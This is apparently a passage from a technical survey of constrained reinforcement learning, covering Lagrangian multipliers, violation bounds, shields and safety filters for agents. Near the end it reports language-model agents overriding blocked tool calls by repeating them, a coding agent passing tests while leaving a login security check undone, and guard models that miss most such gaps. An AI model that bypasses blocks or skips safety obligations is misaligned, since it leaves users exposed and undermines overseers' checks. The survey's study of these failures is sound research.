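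Within a single group, dividing every term by the shared denominator $\sigma_S$ changes the size of the update but not the balance between its parts. The imbalance comes from $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$, so Girgis and colleagues aren't quite right to blame much of the trouble on $\sigma_S$, which they say changes the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. However, $\sigma_S$ differs between groups, so it can change how much each group counts.

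Normalising first has drawbacks too. With 16 rollouts per group, a violation that occurs in 2% of rollouts is absent from 72% of groups, and the agent learns nothing about the rule from those groups under either method. When a violation does appear, it gets a large score because it is rare, and so does a rare false alarm from the checker. The multiplier is also no longer simply the number of refunds that one violation cancels out. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, and justify it with experiments.

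The simplest of these is a 10-by-10 grid with lava on 20% of the squares and a battery that the agent must recharge. Lava and low battery each had a violation limit of 1%. When training normalised first, the violation rates rose towards their limits, which let the agent reach its goal more often. When it combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, but the agent did worse at the task. Combining first gave the costs too much weight here, the opposite of its effect in the phone example, presumably because the costs varied more than the sparse reward did.

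In the driving experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters planned routes through recorded traffic scenes. It had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. These are results on real scenes, where the overall score falls to zero for any scene with a serious violation:

| Training | No collision caused | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
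|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO with hand-tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Normalising first gave the best overall score, but no method met the 99% limit for collisions or for the drivable area. PPO with a multiplier caused far fewer collisions and also scored higher on a set of harder, synthetic scenes, 0.536 against 0.516. Unlike Constrained GRPO, it needs a second model of the same size. The hand-tuned weights are a weak baseline, because Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights.

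The last experiment used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was a constraint, along with two rules about the answer's format:

| Model size | Required correctness | Combined first | Normalised first | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

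Normalising before combining worked better than combining first at every model size, but it made the largest model's answers longer, averaging 257 tokens instead of 120. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the required rates on the training problems. They call the drop on new problems "a small shift", though it was almost ten percentage points for the model with 3 billion parameters. A limit that holds on training disputes may fail by a similar margin when customers bring different ones.

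Researchers have begun to apply the method to language-model agents that act over many steps. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies it to simulated clinical decisions and removes inadmissible actions before the agent chooses. None of these experiments involved learning on live systems.

### What a limit on the average permits

A CMDP limits only an average, so an agent can meet the limit despite a few very bad disputes, even when violations are weighted by severity. If discussing an account without authentication has a weight of 10, one such breach in 200 disputes still meets a limit of 0.05 per dispute.

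*Saute RL* reports that, for a simulated car, the average cost during training was 19.88 without constraints and 13.72 with a PID multiplier. But the cost exceeded in only 1% of episodes rose from 68 to 83, so the worst episodes apparently got worse. A limit that must hold in every run needs a different mechanism, such as a filter on actions.

The best policy for an average limit may also be a lottery. An earlier example had a limit of 10 violations per 100 disputes and three policies:

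| Policy | Refunds per 100 disputes | Violations per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 0 |
| Moderate | 55 | 10 |
| Reckless | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious or reckless, by coin toss | 65 | 10 |

The coin toss meets the limit and gets ten more refunds than the moderate policy, but it is hard to find by adjusting a multiplier. When the multiplier is below 1.5 refunds per violation, the reckless policy scores best, and when it is above 1.5, the cautious policy does, so training can swing between the two forever. The average over all updates may meet the limit because the cautious stretches offset the reckless ones. But if training stops during a reckless stretch, the designer deploys a policy with twice the permitted violations.

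A limit that is too strict can leave the agent stuck doing nothing. The phone agent in the earlier estimate committed 0.5 accidental violations per dispute, and a penalty above 1.2 led it into the inaction trap. With a limit of 0.05, a step size of 2 and a starting multiplier of 0.5, a single update raises the multiplier to 1.4, which is above that threshold. Doing nothing meets the limit, so the multiplier would then start to fall. But if every rollout in a GRPO group does nothing, the group provides no learning signal, and the agent can't learn to start calling again even when the penalty is lower.

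If no policy the agent can find meets the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to end a trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. The target was to achieve this in 99% of runs, but late in training the controller succeeded in 75.4% on average, and the multiplier stayed near its cap of 350 throughout. The cap mattered because too strong a penalty lowered the success rate. In single runs, the rate was 39.8% with a multiplier of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1,000.

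Girgis and colleagues warn that when there are several rules, one impossible limit can stall progress on the others. In their method the weights add up to 1, so an impossible rule gradually takes weight away from everything else. A limit of zero has a similar effect in the ordinary method, because the violation rate can never be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall.

### Choosing a penalty or a limit

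| | Fixed penalty | Limit with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | How many refunds one violation is worth | How many violations are acceptable |
| What training determines | The violation rate | The penalty |
| Other settings | Any schedule for changing the penalty | Starting multiplier, step size, PID constants and perhaps a cap |
| When the agent improves | The penalty may no longer suit it | The penalty adjusts, with a delay |
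| Typical failure | Frequent violations or inaction | Oscillation, or a penalty that climbs too high |

A limit is easier to explain to a customer or a regulator, and it keeps its meaning if the designer rescales the reward. The designer still has to tune the other settings, which depend on the reward's scale. Stooke and colleagues note that scaling every reward by ten requires scaling the starting multiplier and the PID constants by ten too, unless training corrects for scale. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

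Adjusting a multiplier also requires a reliable measurement of the violation rate. An agent that breaks a rule in exactly 5% of disputes will show no violations in 36% of batches of 20, and each of those batches lowers the penalty. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 475 disputes per measurement. A simulator can easily run that many, but a phone agent might need months to handle them.

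One compromise is to train in a simulated call centre until the multiplier settles, then start live training with that value. The agent would start with a sensible penalty, and later updates could be small. The simulator must closely resemble the real calls, because in Spoor and colleagues' tests the best multiplier did not carry over even between similar navigation tasks.

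## Counting violations while the agent is still learning

A multiplier that settles at the right value produces a policy that meets the limit, but it doesn't undo the violations made before then. The fast and careful learners in the earlier comparison differed in those violations. Proofs of convergence mostly concern the end of training. Some show that the average of all the policies approaches the best permitted one, while others show that the latest policy does, which is called last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that even last-iterate convergence concerns the policy that training returns, not the whole path of learning.

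An agent that improves steadily can still do a lot of harm while it learns. Suppose the phone agent's expected cost in dispute $k$ exceeds the limit by $1/\sqrt{k}$. By the 10,000th dispute the excess is only 0.01, so the policy is converging. But the excesses add up to about 199 by then, and their total grows without bound.

### Errors that cancel

Theorists add up excesses in two ways. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$, $J_C(\pi_k)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. After $K$ episodes,

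$$\text{weak violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right),\qquad \text{strong violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[J_C(\pi_k)-d\right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In weak violation, an episode below the limit cancels one above it. Strong violation gives no such credit.

The previous section had a reckless policy with 20 violations per 100 disputes, a cautious one with none, and a limit of 10. Count each block of 100 disputes as one episode, and suppose training swings between the two:

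| Episode | Policy | Cost | Weak total | Strong total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reckless | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Cautious | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Reckless | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | Cautious | 0 | 0 | 20 |

After 1,000 episodes, the weak violation total is still zero and the strong total is 5,000. Rewards cancel in the same way. The reckless policy gets 80 refunds and the cautious one 50, so this learner averages 65, the same as the best permitted policy. Its weak regret is therefore also zero, although it breaks the limit in every other episode.

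A bound on strong violation also bounds the number of episodes that exceed the limit by a given amount or more. If the total strong violation is at most 200, no more than 20 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 10 or more. When the limit is zero, the two measures are equal, because a cost can't be negative.

Strong violation also has a loophole, because it uses expected costs. If the agent repeats the previous section's coin toss before every episode, its strong violation is zero, but about half of its episodes cost 20.

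### From an open question to a regularised multiplier

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed two families of algorithms for an unknown CMDP. One solves a linear program in every episode to find the best visit counts, and they bounded its strong violation by a multiple of $\sqrt{K}$. The other uses the Lagrangian and takes much less computation, but they could bound only its signed sum of violations. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

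*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer. Its algorithm also has strong violation of order $\sqrt{K}$, but it has to start by repeatedly running a policy already known to be safe, and it solves a fairly compute-intensive optimisation problem in each later episode.

A year later Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved the first such result for an efficient method that updates the policy and the multiplier together. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

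$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right) + \tau\left(\mathrm{Ent}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when its choices are more random, and τ sets the strength of both terms. Training changes the policy to raise $L_\tau$ and changes the multiplier to lower it. For a task with a single step, where action $a$ has reward $r(a)$ and cost $c(a)$, the updates are

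$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \pi_k(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta\left(r(a)-\lambda_k c(a)\right)}$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}\left((1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right),\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\right)$$

where η is the step size. With several steps, an estimate of the total still to come replaces $r(a)-\lambda_k c(a)$. The estimates are optimistic about actions the agent has seldom tried, so that it explores them.

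Setting τ to zero gives the ordinary method, which overshoots as described earlier because past updates to the multiplier and the policy accumulate without decaying. With τ above zero, each update first shrinks these accumulated totals by a fraction ητ. The entropy term pulls the policy back towards equal action probabilities, the quadratic term pulls the multiplier back towards zero, and the oscillations die out, much as friction stops a pendulum.

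The damping has a price. The multiplier stops moving only when

$$J_C(\pi)-d = \tau\lambda$$

so the agent comes to rest slightly above its limit. Treat the choice between the reckless and cautious policies as a single action. With τ = 2, the process settles at a multiplier of 1.44 and 12.9 violations per 100 disputes. With τ = 0.2, it settles at 1.50 and 10.3, but the damping is weaker.

Müller and colleagues therefore make τ smaller when the agent will have more episodes. Their bound on both strong regret and strong violation grows as $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. The bound on the average excess therefore falls only as $K^{-1/14}$, and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Still, the bound shows that the algorithm can't keep breaking the limit at a constant rate forever.

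The simulation results look better than the bound. Müller and colleagues generated a random problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint that conflicted with the reward. Over five runs, the ordinary method kept oscillating while the regularised one settled down. Yet the ordinary method had the lower weak regret, which shows how misleading that measure can be. Changing the ordinary method's step size made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller.

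The settings from the proof took many episodes to show any benefit, so the plotted results use the best of six settings tried for each algorithm. If this tuning had been done on live calls, each of the six trials would have had its own violations.

### Room to spare

These proofs rely on the *Slater condition*, which requires some policy to stay strictly below every limit. The cautious policy commits no violations, so with a limit of 10 it has a margin of 10.

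The margin matters because it limits how high the multiplier needs to go. At the ideal multiplier λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the best permitted one. Comparing that policy with a safe one whose margin is ξ gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_R(\text{best permitted}) - J_R(\text{safe})}{\xi}$$

For the phone agent, this bound is (65 − 50)/10 = 1.5, the value at which the reckless and cautious policies tie. If the safe policy won the same 50 refunds but had a margin of only 1, the bound would be 15. The algorithm can use such a bound to cap its multiplier. Müller and colleagues say that their method needs no prior knowledge of the problem, but the step size and cap in their theorem both depend on the margin, so a designer would need at least a cautious guess at the margin.

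A limit of zero violations fails the Slater condition, because no policy can commit fewer than zero. So the proofs don't cover a rule that the agent must never break, such as the ban on calling after a refusal.

Later algorithms improved on $K^{0.93}$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced both bounds to $\sqrt{K}$, so halving the average excess takes only four times as many episodes. Its multiplier is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, and otherwise a large fixed value that depends on the margin. The policy update comes from a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily, so it can handle the multiplier's jumps between these two values. The guarantee doesn't cover the final policy on its own.

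*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) keeps the regularisation and adds a safety margin. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, trains against a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes that limit as estimates improve. The margin has to cover the likely error in each episode separately, because extra caution later can't cancel an earlier violation. Strong violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, but strong regret grows as $K^{5/6}$, faster than the $\sqrt{K}$ of Stradi's group.

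A nearly constant bound on total violation can still be very large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial period whose length contains a factor of $H^9$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With five steps, that factor is about two million. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 in their experiments because the theoretical margin was too conservative. The near-zero violations they observed are encouraging, but the experiments don't test the schedule in the theorem.

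### No violation in any episode

Some applications can't tolerate even a constant total violation. But an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell which actions are unsafe until it tries them, so guaranteeing zero violation requires prior knowledge, usually a specific safe policy and an upper bound on its cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safe policy must be known, not merely exist, and gives the example of a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits. For the phone agent, an obvious candidate is to hand every case back without calling.

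Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe how to explore from such a starting point:

1. From the data so far, compute a policy that looks promising under optimistic assumptions.
2. Compute $w$, the highest cost this policy could plausibly have.
3. If $w$ is within the limit $d$, run the new policy.
4. Otherwise, run the safe policy, whose cost is at most $b$, with probability

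$$p = \frac{w-d}{w-b}$$

and the new policy the rest of the time.

The expected cost is then at most $pb + (1-p)w = d$. With a limit of 10, the share of episodes available for exploration is:

| Highest plausible cost of the new policy | Safe policy costs 4 | Safe policy costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 3% |
| 20 | 38% | 9% |
| 12 | 75% | 33% |
| 10 or less | 100% | 100% |

A safe policy that barely meets the limit leaves little room to explore, so Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by looking for a safer one. It compares an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have with a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin. It stops searching once a known margin is at least half the optimistic estimate, and uses the policy with that margin as the safe policy for the rest of training.

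Regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(m\rho)$, leaving out other factors, where $m$ is the original margin and $\rho$ is the largest possible margin. With $m = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a million episodes, this comes to 2,200. Keeping the original safe policy throughout would give $\sqrt{K}/m$, or 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve the bound's dependence on $K$, $m$ and $\rho$ by more than logarithmic factors.

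"Zero violation" here means only that the expected cost stays within the limit when averaged over the agent's random choice of policy. The agent makes that choice at the start of an episode and follows the chosen policy to the end. If a new policy's true expected cost is 20 and the safe one's is 4, three episodes in eight have an expected cost of twice the limit. This is the coin-toss loophole again, and the average doesn't help a customer whose dispute is handled by the new policy.

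The guarantee weakens only gradually as the algorithm starts with less prior knowledge. Li and colleagues show that when their algorithm has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, it can keep violations at zero by estimating the cost conservatively. If it also has to find a safe policy, the total violation is no longer zero but stays below a constant.

### What the 2026 bounds guarantee

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a good policy. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and the agent already has the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the returned policy may fall short of the best return by ε and exceed the limit by ε. This takes about

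$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, no more than the same task without constraints. Under *strict feasibility*, the returned policy must meet the limit exactly, and the number rises to

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

where ζ is the largest margin any policy has, which the designer must supply. Both results match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

However, strict feasibility doesn't guarantee safe learning. The returned policy is drawn at random from all the policies used in training, and the proof bounds only weak violation. The learner that alternates between costs of 20 and 0 would satisfy the violation half of this guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite bounded violation during training as a motivation, but their theorems don't rule out large violations in individual episodes.

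Limits on single steps close the coin-toss loophole. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) require the average cost of each action to stay below a threshold, and they measure violations by adding up how far the average cost of each action taken exceeds it. An action is safe if its cost is low enough and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. A safe policy must exist, but the agent doesn't need to start with one, and it may exceed the threshold while it learns. Their algorithm, SVAE, treats an action as possibly safe until the data rule it out.

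Some actions take much longer to rule out than others. If an action's cost is 0.1 above the threshold, the agent needs on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ tries to rule it out. Another action might look harmless but lead, 1% of the time, to a state whose only action has a cost 0.1 above the threshold. The agent then needs about 100 visits to that state, which takes about 10,000 tries of the original action. For the phone agent, this might be a menu option that occasionally connects it to a department where every reply breaks a rule.

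The next table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The regret bounds in the first two rows follow from the episode counts above. In the last row, $V$ is the largest variance of the return among safe policies, and $C$ measures how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions.

| Setting | Main assumption | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | Known rewards and costs | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | Weak total of at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ |
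| Strict feasibility | Known rewards, costs and largest margin ζ | $\sqrt{SAH^5K}/\zeta$ | Weak total of at most 0 |
| Rewards that change arbitrarily, hard limits | A known safe policy with margin $m$ | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(m\rho)$ | 0 in every episode, in expectation |
| Step-wise limits | Some safe policy exists | $\sqrt{SAHKV} + S\sqrt{AH^3\min(K,C)} + S^2AH^2$ | Strong total of at most $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$ |

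All of these bounds hold with high probability. If every action above the threshold exceeds it by at least Δ, the last of the violation bounds improves to $SAH/\Delta + S^2AH^2$, which hardly grows with the number of episodes.

### The size of a real budget

The phone agent had 1,600 states in the earlier count, which included its clock, counter and flags. If it has ten actions and 20 steps per dispute, relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 takes about 13 billion disputes, and strict feasibility with a margin of 0.1 violations per dispute takes about 500 trillion. The step-wise violation bound includes $S^2AH^2$, which is about 10 billion here. An agent can accumulate at most 20 units of violation in a 20-step dispute, so for the first 500 million disputes the bound is no tighter than that maximum.

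The numbers are large because these models treat every state as a separate entry in a table and guard against the worst environment of that size. Loose proofs don't explain most of it, at least for Liu's group, whose upper bounds match the lower bounds. A pretrained language model doesn't start from scratch, so its numbers should be far smaller. But the proofs don't cover such a model, and most of the work of extending them from tables to neural networks remains to be done. The proofs also assume that the agent observes the cost of each action, whereas a phone agent may not recognise a refusal.

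Designers can still use the methods without the guarantees. Shrinking the multiplier slightly at each update requires only a tiny code change. Starting with a limit of 5 violations per 100 disputes and raising it to 10 once the estimates are reliable leaves room for early mistakes. Designers should check whether either change helps by plotting the sum of positive excesses, because a running average could make the alternating learner look perfectly safe.

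## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

The learners in the previous section must discover which actions are unsafe, and the proofs allow for billions of disputes in the process. A designer who already knows the rules can put a filter between the policy and the world. The policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on, replaces it or rejects it.

The simplest filter checks only whether the rules permit the proposed action. This isn't enough when a permitted action leads to a state from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking a rule.

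### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced a filter that plans ahead. They compute this shield before learning starts. For the rule that the agent must authenticate before the account changes, the steps are:

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, here $\Box(\text{change} \rightarrow \text{authenticated})$, and translate it into an automaton with an error state.
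2. Build a rough model of the environment that lists what can follow each action. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment can do.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state.
4. Compute the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
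5. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

Suppose the company's voice menu has an express line for account changes. Choosing it files a change without requiring identification, and the change takes effect when the call ends.

| State | Actions and where they can lead | Rule broken? | In winning region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main menu, not authenticated | Authenticate (accepted, or back to the menu); choose the express line; hang up | No | Yes |
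| Express line, not authenticated | Hang up, or wait until the line disconnects; both change the account | No | No |
| Authenticated | Any action, with no possible breach | No | Yes |
| Call over, account unchanged | None needed | No | Yes |
| Account changed without authentication | None can repair the breach | Yes | No |

The calculation starts with the four states in which the rule is unbroken. It then removes any state where no action is certain to keep the agent in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass removes the express line. The second removes nothing, because an agent at the main menu can still authenticate or hang up. The shield therefore blocks the express line until the agent has authenticated, even though choosing it does not itself break the rule. If the line asked for identification on nine calls out of ten, the shield would still block it, because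 a breach would remain possible.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must hold less than 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to two litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the agent's choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield interfere as little as possible, meaning they block an action only if it could lead to a breach in some environment that fits the model.

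### Limits on continuous actions

A designer can't list every position and speed of a robot arm. The continuous counterpart of the winning region uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. If the state changes at the rate $m(s) + b(s)a$ under action $a$, the filter permits only actions for which

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\left(m(s)+b(s)\,a\right) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

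where α is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, so $h$ may fall quickly when it is large but may not fall at all when it reaches zero. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, print the inequality without the minus sign, which would require an arm that is already safe to keep moving further from danger.

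Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person who is standing still. Let $h$ be the distance minus 10 centimetres, let $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, and let the action set the arm's speed directly. The arm may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away, and not at all when it is 10 centimetres away. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed. Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part, especially when obstacles move, because every safe state must have a permitted action.

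### Budgets that hold at every moment

The phone agent's limit of three calls applies to each dispute, so an expected-cost limit, which lets cheap disputes offset expensive ones, doesn't capture it. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study *anytime constraints*, under which the running total must stay within the budget $B$ at every step of every possible run:

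$$\Pr\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right] = 1$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps.

An agent needs to remember its past costs to use such a budget well. Suppose reaching the right department takes one call in half of all disputes and three in the rest. An agent that has kept count can call again if it took one call and stop if it took three. Without a count, it must either stop in both cases or break the limit in the three-call disputes.

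The running total is all the agent needs to remember about its costs. McMahan and Zhu add it to the state and allow an action only if its largest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, whose best policy never needs to choose at random, unlike the best policy under an average limit, which tossed a coin. Because the check looks only one step ahead, the agent can reach a state where no action fits the budget, unless a zero-cost action is always available. The phone agent always has one because it can hand the case back.

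Finding the best policy can still be very hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step, the agent takes or skips one item. Taking an item earns its value as reward and incurs its weight as cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. The best policy then solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard.

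The problem gets harder as the number of possible totals grows. Thirty optional purchases with finely graded prices can produce over a billion totals, but the phone agent's call count has only four permitted values, from zero to three. For harder cases, McMahan and Zhu give algorithms that match the best reward but may exceed the budget by a small amount that can be chosen. They are efficient when no single cost is too large.

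### What a filter does to learning

Suppose the agent proposes to dial after a refusal, and the filter hands the case back instead. Training can record this step in several ways:

| Action that training records | Reward it receives |
|---|---|
| Proposed | What followed the executed action |
| Proposed | The same, minus a penalty for the intervention |
| Executed | What followed the executed action |
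| Both | The proposed action gets the penalty, the executed one does not |

Whether to record the proposed action or the filter's action depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from actions that the current policy chose, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) says that they must record the proposed action. Off-policy methods can learn from other policies' actions, so they can also treat the filter as an expert and record its action.

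Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. No filtered agent broke a safety rule, while unfiltered agents still broke rules after training had converged. On average, penalising interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random one. A random substitute is usually further from what the policy would have done, which is a particular problem for PPO.

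The Munich result comes from a single, fairly simple task and isn't a general rule. When Alshiekh's group tested agents in a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent trained without intervention penalties found the best route. A penalty may have made the others keep too far from the opponent.

Without a penalty, an agent has no reason to stop proposing forbidden actions, because the filter always corrects them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the agent may do badly if someone removes the filter. A penalty reduces this dependence but doesn't guarantee a safe policy, so Alshiekh's group keep the shield on after training whether or not they used a penalty.

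An agent that depends on a filter need not perform worse if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could lead out of the largest set of states where safety can be maintained. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The best policy with the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy, even if nobody tells the agent that the filter exists. The theorem concerns performance after learning has converged, and an overcautious filter would still rule out some good policies.

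The agent should also train with the filter it will use later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a real drone followed its course badly when they added a filter to a controller trained without one. Such controllers can "chatter", meaning that they repeatedly push against a limit and the filter stops them. The robotics papers *FAITH* (2026) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) train the policy through its filter so that the policy adapts to the filter's interventions.

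For the phone agent, a designer could block a forbidden call and also penalise the tokens the agent generated to propose it, as in Li and Shi's method. The policy would then learn from attempted violations that were blocked before they reached anyone.

### Enforcing procedures on language-model agents

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply temporal logic to agents that use software tools. The same rules can score a finished run, block a tool call or supply a training reward. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied:

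$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

They tested seven models on multi-step procedures with artificial arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each mode. In *block-and-warn*, the program rejects a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. In *soft-block*, repeating the call doesn't help, and the run ends after three violations of the same rule. Each cell gives compliance, then the share of correct final answers:

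| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.325 | 0.717 / 0.300 | 0.623 / 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.508 | 0.961 / 0.911 | 0.877 / 0.500 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.433 | 0.829 / 0.403 | 0.799 / 0.419 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.556 | 0.867 / 0.786 | 0.530 / 0.325 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.989 | 0.896 / 0.842 | 0.937 / 0.911 |
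| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.944 | 0.823 / 0.711 | 0.739 / 0.644 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.828 | 0.891 / 0.767 | 0.724 / 0.597 |
| Average | 0.764 / 0.655 | 0.855 / 0.674 | 0.747 / 0.524 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models, but accuracy fell for five. Average accuracy rose slightly only because two models improved a lot. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model, probably because an agent can't recover once its run has ended. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models, although the paper's text says four. Agents repeated a blocked call unchanged only about 2% of the time, so overriding the block this way explains little of the remaining non-compliance.

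Elkoussy and Perez also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference path. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2%. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't separate the effect of the compliance reward from the effects of the other two.

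### Required actions that the agent leaves out

Elkoussy and Perez's filter blocks a call only if adding it to the path so far would break a rule no matter what the agent does next. Suppose the phone agent must eventually tell the customer the refund's reference number. It can still do so until the dispute ends, so there is no forbidden action to block. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls required safety actions that an agent has not performed *unfulfilled obligations*. In one example, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login. The option passed the functional tests, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could continue to work.

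Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that passed a benchmark's functional tests, 56.92% left a safety obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action, with some runs doing both. Safety tests identified the unsafe runs, and another language model then labeled the type of problem, so the split between the two types is less certain than the number of unsafe runs.

A filter can enforce a known obligation by blocking the agent from finishing until it has done the required action. When nobody has listed the obligations, a *guard model*, which monitors another agent, can try to identify them. Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing models on 240 runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. The best model found 48.97% of these obligations, and three models built as guards found at most 5.60%. Feng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 artificial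 examples. It found 57.52%, but also reported unfulfilled obligations in about 11% of the runs that had none.

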